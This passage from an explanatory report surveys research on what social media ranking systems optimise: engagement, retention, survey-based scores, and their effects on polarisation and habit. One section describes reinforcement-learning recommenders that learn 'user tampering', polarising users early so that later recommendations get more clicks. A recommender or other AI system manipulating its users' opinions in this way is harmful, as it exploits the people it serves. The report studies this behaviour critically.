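| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | **+0.08** | 0.00 (not significant) |
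| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | **+0.12** | +0.01 (not significant) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | **+0.12** | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility to the other party | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Engagement with X | **+0.14** | −0.06 (not significant) |

25% of the people who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Opinions seem to have changed mainly among Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

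The two columns show different effects, not merely one significant result and one inconclusive one. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the combined measure would have fallen by about 0.12 SD. The estimate was slightly positive, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 SD either way, which rules out a fall of that size.

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is whom people follow. They collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts differed less, at 33.0% and 32.0%. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological feed, and posts from political activists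 made up 27.3% and 21.5%.

People who switched to the algorithmic feed started following some of the accounts they found there. By the end of the study, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of people who had switched also contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not, so they would still receive those posts if they later turned the algorithm off. Among people who had been using the algorithm before the study, switching it off did not significantly change whom they followed.

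Guess and colleagues found no effect when they moved participants from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. This could be because the algorithm had already influenced which accounts the participants followed, and therefore what they saw in the chronological feed.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. The study did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people, so its evidence that the effect lasts comes from comparing two groups. Users have to choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, could account for some of it. The results for switching the algorithm on come from only 1,206 people, 556 of whom shared the list of accounts they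 followed.

It is also uncertain how much of the shift came from ranking by engagement. The algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and its ranking reflects any other goals the company has. Gauthier and colleagues say the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, though they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

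The lack of any effect on hostility between parties is surprising because, in the Twitter audit a few months earlier, the algorithm's tweets made people feel worse about their opponents. But participants in the audit answered immediately after reading each tweet, whereas Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people about their general attitudes after seven weeks, when a momentary reaction could have faded.

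### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching users to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and the effects may cancel out. A more precise experiment changes only how often people see one type of post.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment conducted on X without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that reordered their feed before they saw it. For about a week, the system identified posts expressing any of eight kinds of antidemocratic attitude or hostility towards political opponents, and moved them up for some participants and down for others.

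The experiment measured affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Researchers often measure this with a "feeling thermometer" that runs from 0 to 100. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises the effect as 2.1 points, compared with an average increase in the United States of about 0.6 points a year over recent decades. The experiment shows that the order of posts can affect feelings about opponents, at least briefly. It doesn't show how much X's ordinary ranking contributes to polarisation, because the researchers chose how far to move the posts.

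Stray and colleagues used the same technique for longer and on more services. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X when they used a desktop computer. A control group kept the ordinary ranking, and the others received one of five alternatives:

- moving up posts that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning;
- doing the same while moving down insults, outrage and similar material;
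- replacing political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- replacing political posts with ones that a language model predicted would interest people in both parties;
- adding news from credible sources across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 SD and the gap on the thermometer by about 1.5 points. Two of them significantly reduced the index on their own, by 0.042 SD for the version that also moved hostile posts down and 0.044 SD for the version that added news. The study found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence.

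The effect is small, and the evidence for it isn't overwhelming. The researchers tested ten main outcomes. If none had changed, ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. The finding is more credible because all five alternatives moved polarisation in the same direction and the result resembles the one from X. The true effect of such a ranking could be larger than the measured one, since the extension couldn't change what participants saw on their phones, and creators had no reason to adapt to a feed that so few people used.

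The less polarising feeds reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes, so such feeds don't always hold less attention. Participants reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 SD, mainly because of the versions that added news or challenged stereotypes. The version that moved compassionate posts up and hostile ones down did not significantly worsen people's experiences, which makes it the most promising of the five.

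### How a feed could gain by changing its users

In all of these experiments, any change in users could be a side effect of showing them engaging posts. More worryingly, a ranking system could be rewarded for changing its users if it maximises engagement over many steps instead of just the next one.

Suppose a user clicks on 50% of moderate political posts and 40% of partisan ones. After seeing ten partisan posts, the user becomes more partisan and clicks on 80% of partisan posts from then on. A system that maximizes the chance of the next click will always show moderate posts and will get 50 clicks from 100 posts. A system that maximizes total clicks will show partisan posts from the start. It will get four clicks from the first ten and 72 from the other 90, or 76 altogether. Changing the user in this way gets more clicks than showing only moderate posts if the user will see at least 14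 posts.

A recommender system can learn to change its users' opinions in ways that make them more likely to click on later recommendations. It can do this without any concept of politics or persuasion, by trying different sequences of recommendations and learning which ones produce more clicks. Systems learn this way through reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning that rewards them for the results of a series of actions. Evans and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this behaviour "user tampering". In their simulation, a standard learning algorithm polarised users with its early recommendations so that its later ones would succeed more reliably.

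Becoming easier to please isn't always bad for the user. A music service that introduces someone to jazz may follow the same pattern, losing clicks at first and then gaining them for a long time, and the listener may be grateful. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) therefore allows for some change. It proposes using past records to predict how a new system would alter people's preferences before it goes live. The company would then penalise systems whose effects differ too much from changes it considers safe, such as those that would occur under some neutral way of choosing items. The method worked on simulated users, but data can't determine which changes are safe, so someone still has to decide.

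In a model, a feed can change people without long-term planning. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) describes a simple model by Rossi and colleagues with one user and two articles, one at each extreme of an issue. The recommender favours whichever article has attracted clicks. Each article the user reads moves their opinion towards it, and a more extreme opinion makes them click more, so the two effects reinforce each other.

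Davidson and Ye extended this to many users, who could like, dislike or ignore an item and watch more or less of it. Populations that began with neutral opinions tended to become polarised, while those already polarised did not become more so. Polarisation fell when the recommender also gave weight to items popular with everyone. They also review a different model, by Perra and Rocha, in which all but one of several ranking methods left an even balance of opinions unchanged.

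The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how people respond to what they see. They can show what could happen under those assumptions, but not whether the assumptions hold on a real service. In particular, researchers have to assume how far a person's opinion moves after each video.

Experiments on real users support parts of this account. The X study shows that a feed can change whom people follow, and that people used X more with the algorithm on. The phone study shows that using an app today increases use later, which is perhaps the simplest way for a system to raise engagement by changing someone. Neither study shows that a commercial system has learned to change people because doing so raises engagement. A company could also produce a feed that changes people in this way without reinforcement learning. If it keeps whichever version of its feed has the most active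 users after six months, it will tend to select versions that build habits, even if each version predicts only the next click.

### Rabbit holes on YouTube

Most of the evidence from real users does not support the best-known claim about feeds changing people, that YouTube leads ordinary viewers step by step down a "rabbit hole" to extreme videos. The model by Rossi and colleagues does behave much like this. Gauthier and colleagues found that a feed can influence opinions, but they say that studies of YouTube have found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own.

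Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group of people who already scored high on measures of racial and gender resentment. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. People who didn't subscribe rarely saw recommendations for these channels and rarely followed them. YouTube had announced in 2019 that it would recommend less borderline content, so the data can't rule out that recommendations led users to increasingly extreme videos more often before then.

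*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) separates the recommender's influence from viewers' own choices. In the study, automated accounts started with the viewing histories of real people and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, they watched less partisan material than the people went on to watch, so viewers' own choices were more partisan than the recommendations, at least in that period. The difference was greatest for people who watched a lot of partisan material.

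Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on opinions directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. Across four experiments, they gave nearly 9,000 participants either balanced or slanted recommendations on a video site built to resemble YouTube. The slanted recommendations had limited effects on participants' policy views.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that YouTube's recommendations routinely turn moderate viewers into extremists, but they are less informative about slow changes. Participants used the imitation site only briefly, whereas the X experiment lasted seven weeks and its effects may have depended on people following new accounts. In the browsing study, people mostly reached extremist channels they had already subscribed to, but some of them may have first discovered those channels through a recommendation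 years earlier.

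## Does aiming for return visits instead of minutes solve the problem?

Many companies treat retention as a better goal than watch time because a feed can increase viewing today and still lose the viewer next month. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as the "active choice" to use a platform. Opening the app again usually takes a decision, while watching one more video may not. In the two-selves model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the thoughtful self decides whether to return. But users in that model keep coming back to a feed that is much worse than it could be, so steady visits don't show that a feed serves people well.

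According to Cunningham, company leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up a substantial amount of engagement for it. Most publicly traded platforms report active users in their quarterly results, and Cunningham knows of none that reports total engagement. Individual teams still often have short-term engagement targets, mainly because engagement is easier to measure. Most ranking changes move retention and engagement in the same direction, so outsiders rarely see which one a company would choose.

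### What the holdout groups show

Several companies have compared their ordinary feeds with mostly chronological ones.

| Service | Length of comparison | Effect of the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 10 days | 3% less time spent, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 3 months | 20% less time spent |
| Instagram, 2020 | 3 months | 10% less time spent |
| Twitter, from 2016 | Several years | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

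None of these figures measures return visits. Twitter's users could have seen fewer posts because they opened the app less often or because they left sooner, and Cunningham notes that the published results for Facebook and Instagram omit the effect on daily users. The claim that engagement ranking raises retention therefore rests mostly on insiders' reports, such as Cunningham's range of 1% to 9% more daily users. Participants in the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper also said that people with chronological feeds came back substantially less, and that the effect lasted for months or years. Agreement among people from several companies is good evidence, but outsiders can't check the numbers.

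The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of engagement predictions, because the ordinary feeds used quality scores too, and the chronological feeds typically kept some quality filters and rules for variety. The experiments measured only the effect on viewers. If a whole service switched to a chronological feed, creators and friends would also change their behaviour, and Cunningham expects this would increase the loss of users.

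### When a month and two years give opposite answers

Facebook once removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. Removing the penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertisements, made the most difference. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

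YouTube saw a similar pattern when it lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Three weeks later, watch time was down by 0.5%. By three months it had recovered, and it then rose above the holdout group's. A launch test of one or two weeks would probably have counted against the change.

This is probably because people need time to learn that a feed's headlines disappoint them. The evidence has gaps, since the public account of Facebook's experiment gives no figure for the later fall, and the rest of the ranking probably changed a good deal in two years. But in both cases the short-run and long-run results differed on the same kind of measure, which for YouTube was watch time. Much of the advantage that companies attribute to retention may therefore come from waiting longer before judging a change, which they could also do with an engagement metric.

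Aiming for return visits also helps only with material that eventually puts people off. Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, from "sensitive" content, such as nudity, abuse, hate speech and extreme partisanship. Reducing low-quality content usually raises long-term retention, but reducing sensitive content often lowers it. A company that cared only about return visits would therefore have a reason to leave abusive posts alone. In practice, companies pay to limit them because of moral concerns and pressure from advertisers, regulators and others. Cunningham says content moderation often accounts for around 5% of a platform's total costs, although its effect on retention is typically 0.1% or less.

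### Giving one video credit for a return visit

A ranking system has to score individual items, but a return visit follows a whole session. If someone watches 200 videos on Monday and opens the app on Tuesday, the record doesn't show which videos, if any, brought them back. Cunningham calls an item's effect on long-term retention its "retentiveness" and points out that nobody can observe it directly. Companies have to infer it from experiments.

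Such an experiment is usually impractical for a single video. Suppose half of all users return the next day, and one excellent video raises this to 50.01%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a company would need to show the video to about 390 million people and withhold it from as many others. Few videos reach that many people, and the result would arrive too late to help rank the video.

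Companies therefore look for early signs that predict retention. Workshop participants reported that the most useful signs tend to be deliberate or effortful actions, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment. They also reported that the time someone spent on an item was more informative than whether they saw it. Giving these actions more weight is the simplest way to make a feed aim at retention.

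These early signs are proxies too. In the ShareChat data, the best labels based on watching correlated only weakly with return visits (about 0.1). Keen users may bookmark more posts and come back more often without the bookmarks causing the visits. If so, a feed that encouraged everyone to bookmark would get more bookmarks but few extra visits.

Netflix has a more direct way to estimate what an item contributes. Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, describe a system that makes some recommendations partly at random and records the probability of each choice. If the system had a 10% chance of showing a title, each such showing counts ten times in the analysis, which corrects for the title's rarity. The researchers then estimate how much value Netflix would lose by removing the item and letting the recommender substitute its next choice. For systems with several stages,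 they calculate

contribution = value lost when the item is removed, if it was eligible × probability that it is eligible.

So a niche title can be hard to replace for a few people and still contribute little overall. Guo and colleagues checked the method against 11 experiments in which Netflix had removed rows of titles from its home page, and their estimates explained 82% of the variation in lost engagement. The method can use retention as its outcome instead of clicks, but this check used engagement, so it doesn't show that Netflix can credit titles for return visits as accurately.

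### Rewarding a system for quick returns

Reinforcement learning is a natural choice for delayed outcomes. An early example is Zou, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, a paper from Tsinghua University and the Chinese online retailer JD.com. Its system earns rewards for clicks, for further scrolling and for a quick return:

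return reward = constant ÷ time until the next visit.

The system tries to maximise the current reward plus all later ones, with distant rewards counting for less.

The formula is based on the assumption that satisfied customers come back sooner. But it gives by far the largest rewards for very frequent checking. With a constant of 1 and time in days, a return after a week earns 0.14, a return after a day earns 1, and a return after an hour earns 24. Getting an hourly visitor to return every half hour adds 24 to the reward for each visit, while getting a weekly visitor to come twice a week adds 0.14.

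Training such a system is also difficult. It would need an enormous number of trials, and its early mistakes would annoy real customers. It could learn from past records instead, but estimates based on complete sequences of visits are very noisy, and methods that build each prediction on other predictions can become unstable. Zou and colleagues trained a second network to imitate customers and used it to train the recommender, which then did better than earlier methods on synthetic data and on records from an online shop.

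Companies have since tried this approach on live services. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) discusses one system that learned to shorten the time between visits. The system's developers reported results for 150 days, but Ma argues that even this may not have been long enough to show where the number of users would settle.

### Separating lasting benefit from momentary pull

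*System-2 Recommenders* takes a different approach. It treats the timing of return visits as evidence about what benefits a user, and then ranks items by the estimated benefit. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research laboratory, assume that each session can bring a person back in two ways. A session that was hard to put down creates a strong urge to return that soon fades. A useful session makes the person slightly more likely to return for much longer. In symbols,

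rate of visits = base rate + Σ (*a*₁*b*₁e^(−*b*₁*s*) + *a*₂*b*₂e^(−*b*₂*s*)),

where the sum runs over past sessions and *s* is the time since each one. On average, a session directly leads to *a*₁ further visits through its momentary pull and *a*₂ through its usefulness. The two effects fade at the rates *b*₁ and *b*₂, and the model assumes that *b*₁ is larger. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while.

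The table compares two sessions, using the paper's simulated fading rates of 4 and 1 and treating one unit of time as a day.

| Session | *a*₁ (pull) | *a*₂ (usefulness) | Extra visits within a day | Extra visits later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.46 | **0.04** | 0.5 |
| Useful | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.35 | **0.15** | 0.5 |

Each session leads directly to half an extra visit, so a company that only counted visits would rate them equally. The timing of those return visits differs, and Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, one can work out from the timing how strongly each user responds to pull and to usefulness.

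The proof requires strong conditions. The two effects must fade at different rates, the user must see a wide variety of items, and what the service shows can't depend on when the user visited before. Most real feeds don't meet the last condition because they respond to recent activity. Even under these conditions, the method needs a great deal of data. One of the paper's simulations used more than a million sessions for a single user, which would take a person who opened an app ten times a day 280 years to produce. Agarwal and colleagues suggest combining the records of people who behave alike, which would make the method more practical but less personal.

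In the simulations, ranking by estimated usefulness gave users the greatest benefit possible. Ranking by engagement, modeled as a mixture of pull and usefulness, gave them only about half as much when pull and usefulness were even slightly opposed. But the researchers generated all the data from their own model, so these results show how well the method works if people behave as the model assumes.

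The model's most doubtful assumption is that lasting effects come from usefulness. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggests that habits can fade slowly too, and the model would count a slow-fading habit as lasting benefit. Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addiction, and they warn against simply maximising daily active users, because a service could raise that number by making every session so gripping that its momentary pull kept bringing people back.

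### Interrupting people so that they return

Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) propose in *Learning to Suggest Breaks* that a feed should sometimes suggest stopping. Most major platforms already offer break reminders, but users have to set them up. Saig and Rosenfeld's system learns when to suggest breaks so that people will use the service more in the long run.

The model borrows equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Use of the service is like the predator and the user's interest like the prey. Good recommendations make people visit more often, but consuming items uses up interest, and interest recovers only gradually. Too much use therefore exhausts the interest that sustains it. If the service answers a share *p* of the user's requests with a break instead of an item, the equations imply that requests eventually settle at

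requests per day = *K*/(1 − *p*) × [1 − *r*/(1 − *p*)].

*K* is higher when interest recovers quickly or items use up little of it. *r* is higher when people drift away easily or the recommendations are weak. For example, let *K* be 10 and *r* be 0.25.

| Share of requests answered with a break | Requests per day | Items seen per day | Interest (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 | **7.5** | 0.25 |
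| 25% | 8.9 | 6.7 | 0.33 |
| 50% | **10** | 5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Breaks on half of all requests raise the number of requests by a third, the largest increase possible here. The user sees a third fewer items and is twice as interested in them. With still more breaks, the user eventually gives up. If *r* is 0.5 or higher, even occasional breaks reduce the number of requests.

Saig and Rosenfeld aim to maximise how often people turn to the service, so their system would choose the third row, whereas one that maximised items watched would choose the first. Aiming for return visits could therefore reduce how much people watch, which may be good for someone who tends to watch too much. But the same person would check the app more often, and several short interruptions can disrupt an afternoon more than one long session. Their method did better than short-sighted alternatives on simulated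 users based on two real datasets. Nobody has yet shown that real people's interest declines and recovers in this way.

### The users who have left

Data on return visits come mostly from people who still use the service. Ma, a researcher at Yelp, uses a simple model to show how much this can mislead a company. New users arrive in every period, and each existing user leaves with probability

(1 − *q*) × (1 − *e*),

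where *q* is the quality of the recommendations that the user gets and *e* stands for everything else that keeps them, such as personality or work, which the service can't observe. Both are either 0.75 or 0.25, and in one example newcomers are evenly divided among the four combinations. The best-served and most loyal users leave at a rate of 6% per period, and those with the lowest values leave at 56%.

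In this example, the average quality of recommendations is 0.5 for newcomers but 0.625 for current users, because many of the people with poor recommendations have already left. A company that studied only its current users would overestimate how good its feed is for newcomers.

Experiments can mislead for a related reason. Suppose that a new algorithm raises quality from 0.25 to 0.44 for the badly served group and lowers it from 0.75 to 0.70 for the well-served group. In the first period, the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6% and average quality rises, so any ordinary test would show an improvement. But the number of users grows for only two periods, then declines and settles about 3.5% below its original level.

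The reversal happens because the two groups change at different speeds. Badly served users come and go quickly, so keeping more of them has an immediate effect. There are many more loyal users, but they leave slowly, so the loss from serving them slightly worse takes longer to build up. A two-week test of retention can fail in the same way as a two-week test of clicks.

Ma chose the numbers to show that this can happen, and the model doesn't show how often it does. It also assumes that people who leave never return. Companies can limit the problem by keeping holdout groups for years and including newcomers as they arrive, but they then have to wait years for results.

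### Habit, notifications and friends

Even perfect data on return visits wouldn't show why people return. Some return out of habit, and others because a notification prompted them. Agarwal and colleagues cite reaching for the phone to check notifications as an example of impulsive behaviour. A company could increase return visits by sending more notifications, without improving its recommendations.

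People also return to an app because their friends use it. The average TikTok user in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues would have preferred that everyone on campus leave the app, but didn't want to leave alone. Such a person counts as a loyal user in retention figures, and might stay even if the feed became slightly worse, as long as their friends stayed.

These influences matter less in a randomised test of two rankings, because people in both groups have similar friends and habits at the start. If both groups also get the same notifications, a difference in return visits must come from the ranking. But a ranking can bring people back by strengthening their habits as well as by showing them better things, and the test can't separate these effects.

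In July 2026, for example, Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told investors that the company had released its largest single improvement to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos. According to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the new system uses more of each person's history and raised the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra visit every 67 days. With 2 billion people using Instagram daily, the increase adds up to at least 3 million extra sessions a day.

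Li said that reshares and time spent had risen particularly strongly, and called both "strong indicators of better content-to-user matching". TechSpot's *Meta is bragging about how its AI keeps people on Instagram* (2026) described the same figure as a sign that Meta was keeping people "hooked". It also noted that the company was facing lawsuits over allegedly addictive recommendations, though those lawsuits concern much more than this release.

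The session figure fits both interpretations, because people will open Instagram more often if they find better videos and also if checking it has become more of a habit. Li's additional evidence doesn't settle the question, since reshares and time spent are also engagement metrics. Better evidence would show whether the extra visits came from people who already opened the app dozens of times a day, whether those people were glad they had opened it, and whether the increase lasted a year.

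## Do surveys, quality scores or users' own instructions make better targets?

Instagram can ask people whether they were glad they opened the app, which session counts can't show. By 2024, five of the seven platforms at the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' paper were using surveys about individual items. Companies also rate items for quality, and they give users buttons, settings and, recently, text boxes for saying what they want. Any of these could replace or supplement engagement as a target, but each has weaknesses in what it measures, how people can game it, whom it leaves out and what it costs.

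### From a few answers to a score for every video

A real service, unlike the feed simulated in the Twitter audit, has to rank items before users have given an opinion of them, and users answer questions about almost none of the items they see. Companies therefore ask a random sample of users about a few items, train a model to predict the answers, and add its predictions to every item's ranking score. This is technically similar to predicting whether a user will click the like button.

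Meta reduces viewers' five-point survey answers to a yes or no for its Facebook Reels survey model. The model identified 66.1% of the videos that matched viewers' interests, compared with 45.4% for the company's earlier rules. Meta gives videos with a high predicted match a modest boost in the ranking and moves those with a low one down.

Surveys can help a company decide how many seconds of viewing a like is worth, which it can't determine from engagement data. If it treats survey answers as the standard, it can find the combination of predicted likes and seconds that best predicts a "yes". Someone still has to choose the survey question and decide how much the predicted answer should count relative to the rest of the score.

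Bakhshi and colleagues publish the rule they used to add such a prediction. If *p* is the predicted probability that a user will say they are likely to return for similar posts, then

- if *p* is above 0.76, the video's score rises by a fixed amount α;
- if *p* is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − *p*);
- otherwise, the score stays the same.

A video with *p* = 0.8 gains α, one with *p* = 0.5 is unaffected, and one with *p* = 0.18 loses 0.2β. The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80% of the boosted predictions would be correct. They accepted 60% for the lower threshold, so a larger share of demotions than of boosts are mistakes.

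YouTube has long used a similar method. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a 2019 paper by Zhao and others described how the service predicts survey responses with a neural network and uses them in ranking. YouTube said in 2021 that it had trained a model on survey responses to predict how everyone else would respond.

So few answers may have little effect on a model that also learns from billions of clicks. At Kuaishou, Li and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small set of parameters trained only on survey answers, so that training on clicks and watch time can't overwrite them. The main ranking model uses the output of these parameters, and a further training step pushes it to order pairs of videos as the survey answers imply.

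### What live trials of survey models found

| Trial | Survey answers and complaints | Use of the service |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels, over 10 million users (Meta) | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Large social media platform, 14 days (Bakhshi and colleagues) | Reported content −1.36%, "not interested" −2.6% | Sessions per user +0.030% |
| Kuaishou, 7 days, first setting (Li and colleagues) | "Satisfied" +0.93%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% | Watch time +0.56% |
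| Kuaishou, 7 days, second setting (Li and colleagues) | "Satisfied" +0.53%, "dissatisfied" −1.13% | Watch time +0.46% |

In these trials, people used the service more and also either gave better answers or complained less. The drop in complaints is the most persuasive result, because Bakhshi and colleagues trained their model on answers about returning, and pressing "not interested" is a different behavior. The rise in sessions is less certain, with a margin of error of 0.026 either way.

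The trials provide little evidence about what happens when surveys and engagement conflict. Companies tend to launch and publicise changes that improve both, so they might never publish a trial in which users were happier but watched less. Giving the predicted survey answer a modest weight can also improve the choice among videos that would all hold attention, without testing whether the company would give up any attention for satisfaction.

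In 2020 Facebook added a survey measure to its ranking of political posts, using predicted answers to the question of whether a post was "worth your time". In a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%, according to documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues. People often rate misinformation as worth their time, but the change could still reduce its views as long as the survey predictions favoured false posts less than predicted comments and shares did.

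### How much is a predicted answer worth?

One platform at the workshop reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, though some models did better. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for 4% of the variation in answers. If both follow normal distributions, the top 1% of items by predicted answer will average about half a standard deviation above the mean in actual answers, compared with 2.7 standard deviations if the predictions were perfect. Part of the shortfall comes from noise in the answers, since someone might rate the same video differently on another day. The predictions may therefore correlate somewhat more strongly with people's real opinions than with their survey answers. They are also more accurate for some subjects and users than others, so a company may need to survey more people about politics,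 for example, than about cats.

Survey answers also depend on wording. Several workshop participants had found that asking users whether a post angers them gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube has used a scale that runs from "not good" through "good", "very good" and "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding", which spreads out the answers of people who liked a video.

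Bakhshi and colleagues tested how much users' answers to three survey questions helped predict whether they would return the next day. Without survey answers, their model was right 78% of the time. Adding users' answers about how likely they were to come back for similar posts raised this to 83%. Answers to the other two questions, whether a video was worth the user's time and whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference.

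The result is useful to a company that wants retention, but it doesn't show that the question about returning is the best measure of value. People can accurately predict that they will return to something they wish they could stop watching. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict return visits will end up with another proxy for retention. The answers that don't predict retention may be the ones that add information the company can't get from retention data.

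People who ignore surveys also differ from those who answer them. In a Google paper, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Traverse, Potter and colleagues (2020) found that users were more likely to respond when they were more satisfied. The remedy is to predict each user's chance of responding and give more weight to answers from people who seldom respond. Suppose a service sends 10,000 surveys to regular users, of whom 4% answer and 80% are satisfied, and 10,000 to newcomers, of whom 1% answer and 40% are satisfied. It receives 400 answers from regulars and 100 from newcomers, and 72% of the answers are "satisfied". If each newcomer's answer counts four times as much as a regular's, the figure falls to 60%, the true rate for the two groups together.

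Traverse and colleagues report that ranking with the corrected predictions raised satisfaction in live experiments. But the correction works only for differences the company can observe. If dissatisfied newcomers are less likely to answer than satisfied newcomers who otherwise look the same, weighting all newcomers equally won't remove the bias. Surveys also miss everyone who has left the service.

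However, surveys are harder to game than likes, because a creator can ask followers to like a video but can't arrange for them to receive a random survey. A creator can still raise the model's prediction of satisfaction by raising the actions it's based on. The main drawback for users is interruption, which is why Kuaishou attaches its question to so few views.

Surveys about a whole service could show whether ranking changes make people more satisfied overall, but most changes are too small to have a detectable effect. Even Facebook's shift to "meaningful social interactions" raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 users found no difference in general well-being. One workshop participant advised measuring something narrow, such as unwanted contact that teenagers receive from strangers.

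### Inferring value from a rare refusal

Another approach uses an explicit signal that users already give, such as pressing "See less often", to work out what their other actions mean. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) applied it to Twitter notifications that recommend tweets. The method treats whether a user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable, and uses the explicit signal as an "anchor" to connect that variable to behaviour.

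The simplest version needs two assumptions about value. Half of all notifications are valued, and nobody presses "See less often" on one that they value. Suppose users press the button on 0.4% of notifications. All of those presses come from the unvalued half, so the rate among unvalued notifications is 0.8%. Now suppose that users press it on only 0.08% of the notifications whose tweets they retweet. If unvalued notifications draw presses at the same 0.8% rate whether or not the user retweets, then one in ten retweeted notifications is unvalued, and a retweet implies a 90% chance of value. In general,

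P(valued | action) = 1 − P(see less | action) / [2 × P(see less)].

This version failed on Twitter's data, where it estimated a negative probability of value for nearly every action. The researchers found that people often click a notification to see what it is before rejecting it. If users press the button on 1.2% of the notifications they click, the formula implies that 150% of clicked notifications are unvalued.

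The full model therefore lets the chance of pressing the button depend on both the notification's value and whether the user has seen, clicked or opened it. This requires an estimate of how often people click notifications they value, which the researchers got by comparing notifications that Twitter had sent at random with those chosen by its algorithm. They assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the algorithm's. If people click 2% of random notifications and 5% of the algorithm's, the click rate for valued notifications must be 8%, because the average of 2% and 8% is 5%. A click on one of the algorithm's notifications then implies an 80% chance that the user valued it, or 8 / (8 + 2).

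The researchers fitted the full model to three days of interactions by millions of users. Taking each action alone, it gave these results:

| Action | Probability that the user values the notification |
|---|---|
| None known (assumed) | 0.50 |
| Clicks it in the notifications tab | 0.65 |
| Opens it from the phone's home screen | 0.69 |
| Watches the tweet's video | 0.77 |
| Follows a link in the tweet | 0.84 |
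| Replies | 0.93 |
| Stays on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 0.95 |

The model also accounts for combinations of actions, which a simple weighted sum can't do. Spending a long time in the app implies a 91% chance of value if the user arrived by opening the notification, but only 64% if they were already in the app and clicked it there.

This is a more principled way to set weights than trial and error, and a company can refit the model as habits change. It also rates dwell time more highly than some earlier comparisons did, since 12 seconds on a tweet counts for slightly more than a reply. But two of its assumptions can still lead it to count engagement as value, the problem it was meant to solve. If Twitter's algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would click its notifications more than random ones whether or not they valued them, and the method would count the extra clicks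 as evidence of value, a risk Milli and colleagues acknowledge. The anchor also captures dissatisfaction only when it makes people press a button. Someone who spends 20 minutes on an infuriating thread and later regrets it may never press "See less often", so the model would count the time as value.

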